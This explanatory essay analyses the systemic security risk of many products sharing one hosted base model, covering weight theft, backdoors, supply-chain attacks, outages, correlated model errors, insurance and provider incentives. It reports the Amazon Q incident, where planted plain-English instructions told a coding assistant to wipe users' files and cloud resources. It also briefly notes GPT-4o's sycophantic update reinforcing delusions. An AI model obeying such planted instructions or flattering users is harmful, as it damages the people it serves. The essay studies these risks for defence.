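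Anthropic has been more open than most about what its defences leave out. In May 2025 it introduced stronger protection for weights with Claude Opus 4, described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). More than a year later, that protection was still not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers with novel methods. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's own document, reports Anthropic's view that no leading developer meets the standard needed to stop them. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its shortfall as normal, but the outside estimates agree with it. Those estimates may be generous, since RAND's SL3 is supposed to cover insiders.

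Providers may be able to do much better. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage argues that weights are easier to protect than most secrets. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a few terabytes, and almost nobody, including the provider's own researchers, needs to handle the file directly. A data centre could therefore let answers out while making it very slow to move the whole model. Brundage doesn't think this would be easy or cheap, and he expects it to require shared research and government help. Anthropic has similarly said that strong protection against misuse by states is probably difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone.

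Known thefts of models are rare. RAND counted one clear case of a leading model leaking irreversibly, Meta's Llama in 2023, and arguably a second, a Mistral model in January 2024. The small number of known cases is weak evidence that hosted models are safe, because RAND also found that most advanced intruders go undetected for years and that governments rarely publicise state attacks.

It is much better for a provider to lose control of access to a model than to lose the weights, because it cannot cut off someone who has the weights. In April 2026, for example, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and got a key to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to only a few organisations. They had access to the model for about two weeks. According to the commentary on the risk report, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning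 about it, and the contractors never got the weights.

### Tampering with the model or the tools around it

RAND's security levels measure protection against theft only. The study set aside data poisoning and outages, so customers can't tell from a provider's level how hard it would be to alter its model. Many defences against theft, such as limiting access to the weights, would also help against tampering, but an attacker can change a few weights without transferring terabytes of data out of the provider's systems.

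Altering a hosted model would threaten products more directly than stealing it, because every product that uses the model would start getting its answers from the altered version. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker doing this to a major provider's base model. That is only mildly reassuring, because the backdoored models Hu and colleagues trained did as well as clean ones on standard tests.

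Attackers have, however, tampered with software that connects people to models. In both cases below, they targeted a tool around the model and did not compromise a base model.

The first was Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that programmers add to their editor and that can run commands on their computers. In July 2025 the tool's build system contained an access token with overly broad permissions, according to *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. An attacker used the token to put malicious code into the tool's public source code, and the release process automatically included it in an official version, 1.84.0.

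According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), the planted material contained plain-English instructions for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources and to keep going until it had finished. The attacker therefore did not need to exploit a weakness in the underlying model's weights. The model would have received the instructions from Amazon's own software and might well have treated them as legitimate.

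AWS found that the code never ran because of a syntax error. Someone who claimed responsibility said they had broken it on purpose, as a warning about Amazon's security. SC Media reports more than 964,000 installations, but that figure covers every version since the extension's launch, and far fewer people may have had version 1.84.0. AWS published its notice on 23 July, six days after the release.

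The second attack, which involved LiteLLM, did real damage. LiteLLM is a free library that lets an application use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers through the same code. It makes switching providers easier, but a great many applications share it. Developers and automated systems install it about 15 to 20 million times a week from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of software written in Python.

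*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, describes how the attackers reached LiteLLM through a security tool. Before each release, LiteLLM scanned its code with a program called Trivy, without fixing which version of Trivy to use. When attackers compromised Trivy, the bad version ran in the same environment that held LiteLLM's long-lived publishing passwords. The attackers took the passwords and, on 24 March 2026, uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI.

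These versions searched computers for passwords, cloud access keys and similar secrets and sent them to the attackers, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). One ran as soon as somebody installed it, while the other ran only if an application used a particular component.

Accounts of the scale differ. LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counts 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives more than 119,000 in 2 hours and 32 minutes. The download rates are fairly similar, so most of the gap between the two counts comes from the length of the window. PyPI's figures are probably the best, because PyPI runs the index and removed the files. Neither count measures the number of victims, since a company's automated systems may install the same package many times a day.

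The attack also reached people who had never chosen to use LiteLLM. FutureSearch found 2,337 other packages on PyPI that listed it as a component, and 88% of them allowed a malicious version to be installed. A developer who installed one of those packages while a malicious version was available could have been infected without knowing that LiteLLM was involved. Developers whose systems were set to install only a particular earlier version were safe.

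One victim was Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). A criminal group later claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of its data. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations (The Next Web, 2026, *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk*). So an attack on a tool that downstream developers use also affected the companies that train base models.

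The reports about Mercor describe stolen data, and none mentions altered training data. Still, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with only 250 documents, and an intruder at a data supplier might be able to add examples to a training set without breaking into the provider.

Mistakes by the attackers limited both incidents. Amazon's customers escaped harm because of a syntax error, and FutureSearch says LiteLLM's malware was noticed because a bug made it start endless copies of itself. A more careful attacker might have stayed hidden for much longer. A model provider that runs outside software near its own release system has the same kind of exposure, and supply-chain attacks are among the 38 ways to steal weights that RAND lists. Neither case proves, however, that providers handle their models as carelessly as these companies handled their passwords.

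### Loss of service

In June 2026 Anthropic's customers lost access to its two newest models for legal rather than technical reasons. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred the company from providing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign national. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days later, after the government lifted the controls.

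According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the government acted because officials were worried about a possible jailbreak, a way to get round the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain security tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written case for the government's position. A reported weakness in one model was enough to cut off all its users, including those whose products had nothing to do with computer security.

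*Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) reports that the suspension affected Anthropic's chat service, its coding and office assistants, and the platform other companies build products on. It also affected people who used the model through intermediaries. Vercel, which runs a gateway that passes requests to many models, suspended Fable 5 for all its users and told them it did not know whether access would return, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order*.

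The damage was probably modest, because few companies can have come to depend on Fable 5 in the few days it had been open to the public, and older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout. A failure that took down all of a provider's models would be much worse, because customers would have to move to another company. Switching might not help if the cause is political. DW reported that OpenAI had also been asked to restrict its latest model, GPT-5.6, in its case to vetted partners.

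The harm from a longer outage is hard to estimate. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* argues that AI already supports much of government and industry, and that the United States should treat it as critical infrastructure. Many of its examples, however, are weak evidence of reliance on foundation models. Banks have used AI to detect fraud for more than a decade, longer than today's foundation models have existed, and machine learning that predicts flight delays need not use a foundation model either. Software development is a better example. The group cites a 2025 survey in which 51% of professional developers used AI tools daily, and many of those tools run on a few hosted models. Developers could presumably still write code during an outage, though more slowly, but a company whose customer service runs entirely on one model might have to suspend that service.

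### How a repair reaches the products

A provider can fix a hosted model for all its customers at once, which is the main security advantage of hosting. A jailbreak of a hosted model may therefore not work for long if the provider learns of it.

One repair may not protect every customer. Many of OpenAI's large business customers were still running older models in early 2026, so a provider may have to fix several versions. A new filter can protect customers' fine-tuned models immediately, but a correction to the base model's weights does not automatically carry over to weights that a customer has already fine-tuned, so somebody has to repeat the fine-tuning or repair each version separately. Access through other companies can also lag behind. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July on the platforms it controls.

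A central fix can also disrupt customers' work. Fable 5 returned with new safeguards, and McCann warned businesses not to expect a simple return to normal. A filter strict enough to stop the reported jailbreak might also refuse some legitimate requests, such as those from a security company looking for vulnerabilities in clients' software with their permission. If a retrained model words its answers slightly differently, even a program unrelated to security may stop working because it expects the old format, and its developer may find out only when customers complain. A provider therefore has some reason to hesitate before fixing a flaw that affects few customers.

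The provider of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version. Each holder then has to hear about it, download it, redo any fine-tuning and test the result. Some will not realise that the warning applies to them, because they got the model from an intermediary that renamed it. Others will not want to update, since a criminal may prefer the flawed version.

The Amazon Q case shows that this is difficult even for ordinary software. AWS withdrew version 1.84.0 to prevent new installations, but the malicious code remained in copies people already had. The company had to ask customers to update and to fix any modified versions they had made. Those customers at least had an update button, whereas a downloaded model is usually just a file without one. After the LiteLLM attack, removing the bad packages did not help people whose passwords had already been stolen. Each of them had to find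 and replace every stolen secret.

If someone steals a hosted model, the provider can keep improving the version its customers use, but it cannot update the stolen copy. The thief can keep using that copy to look for jailbreaks. The provider's best response may be to move customers to a newly trained model, on which those jailbreaks may fail, but this would not stop misuse of the stolen copy.

Holders of open-weight models do get some protection from shutdowns and bad updates in return. The order that disabled Fable 5 for 19 days would not have switched off a model already running on a hospital's own computers. Holders can also wait before accepting a change, which is sometimes safer than accepting it immediately. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations at the time of the attack automatically fetched the newest version, and those installations received the malware. It now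 advises developers to wait a short time, for example three days, before installing new releases, except for urgent security fixes. A customer of a hosted model cannot insist on such a delay, because the provider decides what runs on its servers. If an attacker gained control of the provider's update process, a malicious change could reach customers as quickly as a repair does.

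## Why is one shared flaw worse than many separate ones?

Suppose a thousand products each have a 1% chance every year of a security failure that costs $1 million. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million, or $10 million a year. That figure is the same whether the products fail separately or all together, so average losses alone give no reason to care how many of the products run on one base model.

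But the bad years are much worse if the products share a flaw. If they fail independently, about ten fail in a typical year. The standard deviation, which measures how far a year's total usually strays from the average, is $1 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about $3.1 million. The total exceeds $20 million less than once in 500 years. If all the products share one flaw, no products fail in 99 years out of 100, and in the remaining year they all fail, losing $1 billion. The standard deviation is then about $99.5 million. The worst 5% of years cost an average of about $17 million if the failures are independent and $200 million if the flaw is shared.

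Losing $1 billion at once is usually worse than losing $10 million a year for a century, because firms usually depend on each other. If each firm could pay its own $1 million and no firm depended on another, it might not be much worse. But a hospital whose records system fails can send patients to a neighbouring hospital only if that hospital doesn't have the same problem. The specialists who clean up after attacks can help ten clients in a year but not a thousand in a week. A vendor that owes compensation to all its customers at once may go bankrupt, leaving most of them unpaid.

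### How much sharing it takes

Real products fall somewhere between these extremes, because each has some flaws of its own and some that come from its base model. Let σ² be the variance of one product's yearly loss (the square of its standard deviation), ρ the correlation between the losses of any two products, and n the number of products. Then

variance of the average loss = σ² × [(1 − ρ)/n + ρ]

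The first term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the second does not depend on n, so the variance never falls below ρσ², however many products there are. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) gives this result for AI monitors that share a foundation model and therefore a blind spot, but the algebra is the same for losses. The table applies the result to the example.

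| Correlation between products | Standard deviation, 1,000 products | As a share of expected loss | Same share with 10,000 products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.1 million | 31% | 10% |
| 0.01 | $10.4 million | 104% | 100% |
| 0.1 | $31.6 million | 316% | 315% |
| 1 | $99.5 million | 995% | 995% |

Increasing the number of products tenfold makes the total much more predictable relative to its size if the products are independent, but makes almost no difference if they have a correlation of 0.1.

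A correlation of 0.1 is also easy to reach. It means that if one product fails, the chance that any other given product fails in the same year rises from 1% to about 11%. A flaw in the base model could produce this correlation while accounting for only a tenth of each product's risk. The other nine-tenths could come from the downstream developers' own mistakes, and the shared tenth would still cause about 99% of the variance in the total.

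Nobody seems to have measured the correlation for real AI products. The experiments on inherited jailbreaks suggest it is well above zero for products built on the same model, but below one, because some jailbreaks fail on some derived models and the damage depends on what each product can do.

### When an attacker picks the target

The example treats a security failure like a hardware fault, which happens with a fixed probability. An attacker, by contrast, can look at who depends on what and go after the most valuable target. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but the views in their preliminary paper are their own. They give the attacker two options: break into the shared model, or attack a single target that depends on nothing shared. The shared model is the better target when

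λMK − c_c − Π_c > λv − c_i

The symbols are:

- K, the number of AI agents (or products) that depend on the shared model.

- M, the harm to each of them if the attack on the shared model succeeds.

- λ, how much the attacker gains from each unit of harm. It is low for a thief who can sell only a little of what he damages, and high for a state that wants disruption for its own sake.

- c_c, the cost of breaking into the shared model.

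- Π_c, the expected penalty for attacking something so important, such as arrest or retaliation.

- v and c_i, the harm from attacking the single target and the cost of doing so. Nagaraj and Lee treat the penalty for this attack as negligible.

Solving for K gives the threshold above which the attacker prefers the shared model:

K* = (c_c + Π_c − c_i + λv) / (λM)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a criminal gains 5 cents per dollar of harm and that either attack does $1 million of harm per victim. Breaking into the shared model costs $5 million and carries an expected penalty of $10 million, while attacking a single target costs $10,000. The shared model then becomes the more profitable target once about 301 products use it. For a hostile state that values each dollar of harm at 50 cents and fears no penalty, the threshold is only 11 products. If the provider doubles the cost of breaking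 into its model, these thresholds rise to 401 and 21.

With a thousand dependent products, both attackers would choose the shared model. The provider would have to raise the cost of an attack to about $40 million to deter the criminal and about $500 million to deter the state. In this calculation, the security needed for deterrence rises in proportion to the number of products, so security that was adequate for a provider's first hundred customers may be far too weak once it adds ten thousand more.

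Nagaraj and Lee's examples give thresholds of 35.8 agents for an attacker who fears the penalty and 4.7 for one who cares little about cost. They stress that their parameters are illustrative, so these numbers don't show where the threshold lies for any actual provider. Their model also leaves out a gang's option to send the same phishing email to hundreds of small firms, which makes the alternative to attacking the shared model more attractive and raises the threshold.

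Nagaraj and Lee then let the attacker decide how hard to try. They assume that the attacker's cost rises with the square of the probability of success, so the best probability to aim for is proportional to K, the number of products, until it reaches 100%. The expected loss is then no longer the same for one shared flaw as for many separate ones. Up to that limit, doubling the number of products quadruples the expected loss, because the damage from a successful attack doubles too. The exact rate depends on the assumed cost curve, but the expected loss would still grow faster than the number of products if attackers try harder for a bigger prize.

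They add that past incidents are a poor guide to this risk. Most attackers want money and choose easy, isolated targets, so the record consists mainly of small losses, even if a rarer kind of attacker would target the shared model directly. The argument is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test. A decade without a major attack is what one would expect if the theory is right, but also if providers are well defended.

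### What insurers will cover

Insurers have to charge more to cover shared losses than separate ones. Suppose one insurer covers all thousand products, must be able to pay in nearly any year, and has to earn 5% a year on the capital it sets aside. The expected loss is $10,000 per product whether the flaws are separate or shared. If the products fail independently, $25 million in premiums and capital is ample, and a premium of about $11,000 per product covers the expected loss and the cost of the capital. If they share one flaw, the insurer needs $1 billion, and the premium rises to about $57,000. Few customers would pay nearly six times their expected loss.

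The industry calls this problem accumulation risk. Trout and colleagues list several sources of it in AI, including cloud companies and changes in the law. Dependence on three model providers is among the most prominent. To show how a change can spread, they cite OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model more agreeable. OpenAI found that the model had become sycophantic and sometimes reinforced users' delusions, and it withdrew the update about a week later.

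Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Eight products appeared to cover data poisoning. No product covered the failure of one base model across many policyholders. There is some tension between these findings, because poison in a widely used base model could produce a thousand data-poisoning claims at once. An insurer that priced each policy separately would have charged far too little. (The comparison relies on public descriptions of the products, and the actual contracts may be narrower.)

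Leung and colleagues judge that the failure of a shared model does not meet three of the usual conditions for insurance: losses are not independent, the maximum loss has no clear limit, and the premium would be more than customers would pay. The second point seems overstated, since an insurer can cap each policy and add up the caps to find its maximum loss. The real obstacles are the correlated losses and the price, which the researchers also treat as decisive.

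Insurers have responded mostly by limiting what they cover. Since January 2026, standard wording from the Insurance Services Office has let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley has filed a broader exclusion that extends to directors' and professional liability. According to Trout and colleagues, US regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. Specialist AI policies offer limits of up to $50 million, but insurers keep limits low and exclude events such as large outages at a model provider to control accumulation risk, the risk that many policyholders will claim at once.

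Much of insurers' exposure is in older policies that do not mention AI. An insurer may have to pay claims under these policies without having charged for the risk or knowing which policyholders share a model. Exclusions can also be hard to apply. If an AI customer-service agent gives away confidential data, it may be impossible to tell without detailed logs whether the base model or the policyholder's settings caused the leak.

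The exclusions are only moderate evidence that the danger is large. Insurers often avoid new risks because they lack data, and Trout and colleagues know of no major loss so far from a vulnerability shared by many AI systems. The two papers are also not fully independent. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon co-wrote one, and the other relies on his remark to the Financial Times that insurers can absorb one very large loss but cannot easily price a provider's mistake that hits many customers. The exclusions do establish who would pay. A downstream developer that assumes its insurance covers a flaw in the base model may well be wrong.

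Leung and colleagues consider six ways to fill the gap, from pools owned by the insured firms to a government guarantee like the one for terrorism in the United States. Catastrophe bonds, which pay out when a defined disaster occurs, work well for hurricanes. For AI they would need an agreed trigger, and the length of an outage may be a poor measure of how much customers lose. The researchers expect more providers to promise customers compensation, and more customers to use several vendors, well before any public scheme is in place.

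### The argument over Microsoft

Computer security specialists had a very similar dispute two decades ago, when Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that the dominance of Microsoft's products was itself a security risk. They warned, in a passage quoted in *The Cost of Principle* (2003), that a single blow could disrupt critical infrastructure that relied on one operating system, and concluded: "The goal must be to break the monoculture." According to EDRi, a European digital rights group, they wanted governments to treat competition policy and security policy as connected. Geer's employer, the security firm @stake, fired him over the report, saying that he had not obtained its approval and that the report's views opposed its own.

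Critics made two main replies. An analyst named Gartenberg told Internet News that any popular system attracts attackers, and that Macintosh users had suffered many viruses when Apple had a larger share of the market. If alternatives to Windows grew, attackers would target them too. This is plausible, and it fits Nagaraj and Lee's model, in which popularity draws attacks. But it doesn't remove the risk of simultaneous losses. Four systems with a quarter of the market each might suffer more attacks in total than one dominant system, but no single attack could reach everyone.

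The other reply, from Florian Weimer (2003) on the Full Disclosure mailing list, was about cost. He accepted that diversity was good but preferred that companies put adequate resources into defending a uniform system. He wrote that most companies with such systems had no countermeasures, and many had done nothing about recent waves of malicious software. He thought a company that could not look after one operating system was unlikely to do better with three.

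Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the report, later moved some way towards this position. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he returned to the dispute with Marcus Ranum, who had rejected the original paper. Schneier still compared a monoculture to the single variety of potato that failed in the Irish famine. But he compared computer infrastructure to a bird, which has few young and looks after them carefully, and concluded that protecting existing systems matters even more than diversity. Microsoft had also changed by then. According to Securosis' *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons* (2010), much of the original argument had rested on Microsoft's culture of insecurity, and few people had expected the company to take security seriously.

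Microsoft's improvement is evidence that a dominant supplier can become much more secure, but not that one will do so unprompted or soon enough.

### The case for sharing

Sharing a base model can reduce the total harm if it makes failures rare enough. Suppose that a thousand firms defending their own models each have a 1% chance of failure a year, while a single provider with a large security team has a 0.1% chance. Sharing the provider's model cuts the expected loss from $10 million to $1 million a year, but creates a 0.1% chance each year of losing $1 billion at once. If simultaneous losses do three times as much damage as the same losses spread out, sharing is still better on average, but at twenty times it is worse, because the provider is only ten times less likely to fail. Sharing therefore helps only if the gain in security exceeds the extra damage from failing together. That gain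 would shrink if having a thousand products depend on the provider attracted attacks that raised its chance of failure above 0.1%.

The security gain from sharing a model could well be large. A small software company could not afford to isolate its servers from state hackers or employ a team to look for jailbreaks, so it would probably do worse by training and guarding its own model than by renting one. A provider can also repair a hosted model for all customers at once, although some products may need further work.

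Trout and colleagues give three more reasons to think the shared risk is smaller than it looks. Providers run several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways. Many developers keep a backup from another provider. And companies replace their models so often that a hidden flaw may disappear before anyone exploits it, whereas the harm from a toxic chemical can build up for decades.

Each of these protections is weaker in some cases. A thief who gets into a provider's systems may reach all its model families. In an outage, all the provider's customers may need a backup at the same moment. If a provider with 40% of the market went down and its customers moved to two rivals with 27% and 21%, the rivals' combined traffic would rise by more than 80%, if market share roughly reflects traffic. Trout and colleagues propose common rules for rerouting requests so that the first failure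 does not overload the other providers. Replacing models quickly removes old flaws, but it can also deliver a new one to every customer in the same week.

### Whether a second vendor diversifies the risk

Spreading products among a few providers helps less than one might expect, even if the providers are unrelated. Suppose half of the thousand products move to a second provider whose flaws are independent of the first's. Each year there is then about a 2% chance of losing $500 million and a one in 10,000 chance of losing the full $1 billion. The standard deviation falls from $99.5 million to about $70 million. With ten equal providers it would be about $31 million, still ten times as high as for a thousand independent products.

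Different vendors' models may also fail together. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes the failure of one widely used model from the linked failure of several, which can happen when companies train on similar data or use similar designs. A firm can escape a single model's failure by changing vendor, but the new vendor's model may share the same flaw.

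The largest test of this is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard (71 models), when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard (349 models), it was 42%, against 13%.

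Having the same developer raised agreement between two models by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where agreement rose by about 5.5 points if either model was one standard deviation more accurate. The best models from different companies therefore tended to make the same mistakes, and a business would normally consider these models as replacements for each other. One pair, from Google and the software company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

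Their comparison with random guessing probably exaggerates the problem, since even unrelated models would tend to choose the more tempting wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for this by using the other models' wrong answers as the baseline. It also tried to pick models that fail differently, using compression to measure how much the text of their answers has in common. Under majority vote, groups of five models chosen this way gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. Careful choice therefore helps modestly, and the number of vendors is a poor guide to how different their models are.

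Smaller studies mostly agree. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model from Google and a Qwen model from Alibaba made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes, though the experiment covered very few models. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by different models often failed on the same inputs, but some pairs differed much more than others. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which combining models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently. It attributes this to vendors training on overlapping public text, sometimes building on the same base models, and using the same tests.

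*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. This is weaker evidence of shared flaws than it seems, because if two forecasters each give an unpredictable event a 50% chance, they will both be wrong by the same amount in the same direction whatever happens, even if they work independently.

Complete independence may also be an unfair standard. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) found that programs written by language models had less correlated failures than programs written by people. The two groups tended to fail different tests, so mixing human and AI work may provide more diversity than mixing work from different AI vendors.

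All these studies measure ordinary mistakes. Kim and colleagues did not test whether an attack on one model works on another, and the answer probably depends on the kind of failure:

- An outage or a government order at one provider need not affect another. But Trout and colleagues estimate that three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing that AI agents run on, so two model providers could go down together if they use the same cloud.

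- Theft gives the thief only the stolen model. Its direct effect on customers of other vendors is small, unless the thief uses it to develop jailbreaks that transfer.

- Jailbreaks sometimes cross between families, as they did in the tests on small, older open-weight models.

- A backdoor that an intruder puts into one provider's weights stays with that model and its descendants. One that enters through public web text is different. Two competing providers may collect the same poisoned pages, and a firm that switched between them could then have the same backdoor as before.

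## Why might a provider spend too little on security?

Microsoft became much more secure after years of complaints, which suggests that how much effort a supplier puts into security depends partly on what it stands to lose. A provider of base models may lose far less from a breach than the people who depend on its models. A simple economic model with invented figures shows how this difference could affect the provider's security budget.

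Suppose a provider spends s million dollars a year on security beyond a basic level, and its chance of a serious breach that year is 1/(10 + s). With no extra spending the chance is 10%, and an extra $10 million halves it. A breach costs the provider $200 million in repairs and lost business. Everyone else, including downstream developers, their customers, and people who have never heard of the provider, loses a total of $1,800 million.

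Let L be the loss, in millions of dollars, that whoever sets the budget takes into account. The expected cost for the year is

cost = s + L/(10 + s)

Another million dollars of spending adds 1 to the first term and takes about L/(10 + s)² off the second. The cost is lowest where these two amounts are equal, so

(10 + s)² = L, which gives s = √L − 10

A provider that counts only its own $200 million in losses from a breach spends about $4.1 million on security and accepts a 7.1% chance of a breach. A provider that minimised the total cost to everyone would count all $2,000 million in losses and spend $34.7 million, which lowers the chance to 2.2%. If contracts make the provider bear another $800 million of its customers' losses, it spends $21.6 million.

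| Loss the provider counts | Extra spending | Chance of a breach | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $0 | 10.0% | $200.0 million |
| $200 million | $4.1 million | 7.1% | $145.6 million |
| $500 million | $12.4 million | 4.5% | $101.8 million |
| $1,000 million | $21.6 million | 3.2% | $84.9 million |
| $2,000 million | $34.7 million | 2.2% | $79.4 million |

Once the provider is spending $4.1 million on security, another million would save it only about $0.9 million, so it spends no more. That extra million would also save everyone else about $8.4 million. Raising spending to $34.7 million would leave the provider about $21 million a year worse off and everyone else $87 million better off.

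Society can get most of the benefit of better security even if the provider bears only part of the loss. If contracts make the provider responsible for half of the total loss, society gets about 92% of the possible saving, because the first improvements are the cheapest.

### What the assumptions do

The breach formula assumes that each extra dollar buys less security than the one before. Other formulas with this property also produce a spending gap, though of a different size. If every $10 million instead cut the chance of a breach by 63%, again starting from 10%, the provider would spend $6.9 million, while the best amount for everyone would be $30 million. The two budgets are a little closer than before, but the chances of a breach are further apart, at 5% with the provider's budget and 0.5% with the best one.

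The most important assumption is that other people bear nine-tenths of the loss. If they lost only $200 million, the same as the provider, the best budget for everyone would be $10 million, and the provider's choice of $4.1 million would be a much smaller mistake. If the number of dependent products doubled and other people's losses rose to $3.6 billion, the best budget would be $51.6 million. The provider would still choose $4.1 million unless its own potential loss also grew, as it probably would with more customers to lose.

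The model also treats a loss of $2 billion in one day the same as $2 billion in losses spread over many years, and it assumes that attackers don't prefer widely used targets. Because of these simplifications, it probably underestimates the security budget that would be best for everyone.

### Harm to people outside the decision

Economists have studied this gap in computer security for 25 years. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson argued that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical weaknesses do. One of his examples was fraud at cash machines. In the United States, the bank had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics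 of fraud.

American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security. Anderson thinks this is because they spent the money more effectively. Banking differs between countries in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a provider with weak incentives might have a large security budget and use it badly.

Anderson also repeats a point from the economist Hal Varian about attacks that flood a website with traffic from thousands of hijacked computers. People might spend $100 on software to protect their own computer, but are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop it being used against Amazon or Microsoft. Varian proposed charging the cost of such attacks to the network operators that carry the traffic, since they could pressure their users or supply the software themselves. A provider is in a similar position to the computer owner if a jailbreak of its model mainly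 harms the customers of a downstream developer.

The best-known method for setting a security budget also leaves out these losses. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002), a firm calculates its expected loss by multiplying the chance of an attack, the chance that it succeeds, and the firm's own loss if it does. The firm then increases spending until another dollar would reduce that expected loss by less than a dollar. For two broad classes of formula relating spending to the chance of a breach, the best budget never exceeds about 37% of the loss the firm would expect if it spent nothing. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), where Gordon and Loeb both worked, later presented 37% as a general limit on what is economical.

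In the worked model, the provider's own expected loss without extra spending is $20 million, so the limit is about $7.4 million. The budget that is best for everyone is nearly five times that. A provider could therefore apply the method correctly and still spend far too little from the public's point of view. Some other breach formulas justify spending up to 100% of the firm's expected loss, but that is still only $20 million here.

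Gordon and Loeb also found that a firm may do best to focus on protecting moderately vulnerable information, because the most vulnerable information can be too expensive to protect. A provider might similarly decide not to defend against the leading state hackers, because stopping them could cost more than the provider would lose from a theft, even if it cost less than the total harm the theft would cause.

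### Buyers who cannot judge security

Customers could correct much of the problem by paying more for a well-protected model, but only if they can recognise one. Anderson illustrates this with a market of 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, where only the sellers know which are which. Buyers will therefore offer no more than the average value of $2,000. The owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000.

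Customers may find a model's security harder to judge than a used car's condition. No leading lab publishes its RAND security level, and a model with a backdoor can do as well as a clean one on ordinary tests. If a provider spends $30 million on protection that customers cannot see, it may be unable to charge more than a rival that spent nothing. Outside certification would help, but Anderson points out that it matters who pays for it. Under the Common Criteria, a scheme for evaluating secure products, the vendor pays a commercial laboratory to do the evaluation, whereas under an older American scheme the party that relied on the product did it.

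Customers may not learn about failures afterwards either. Brundage notes that a company could be hacked without the public finding out, in which case its users would suffer while it lost neither money nor reputation. In the worked model, if half of all breaches stayed hidden and cost the provider nothing, its expected loss per breach would fall to $100 million, and it would spend nothing beyond the basic level.

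Brundage also thinks security burdens an AI company mainly through delay rather than expense. Letting fewer employees handle the weights makes it harder for some of them to contribute, and dividing up information leaves fewer people working on each problem. He says a company acting alone could not sustain a measure that halved the speed of its research or drove its researchers to a competitor. If every dollar of security spending also cost the provider a dollar in lost sales, its best security budget in the worked model would again be zero. Some of those sales would go to rivals, though, so society would lose less than the provider.

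Anderson described the same pressure in the software market, where an early lead could decide the winner because users found it costly to switch. He considered it rational for a company in such a market to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Platforms also competed for software developers, who disliked security features that made their work harder. Base models fit this description only partly, because companies often use several at once and the leading provider has changed within a few years. But providers do compete to release models quickly and attract developers, so they probably face some of the same pressure.

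### Losses larger than the firm can pay

Making the provider legally responsible for all $2 billion would close the gap only if the provider could pay. Suppose the company is worth $500 million. It cannot lose more than that, however large the claims, so its owners would spend $12.4 million on security, the budget suited to a $500 million loss. The expected cost to everyone would then be about $22 million a year higher than it needs to be. The largest technology companies could pay $2 billion, so the limit matters mainly for smaller providers and for much larger disasters.

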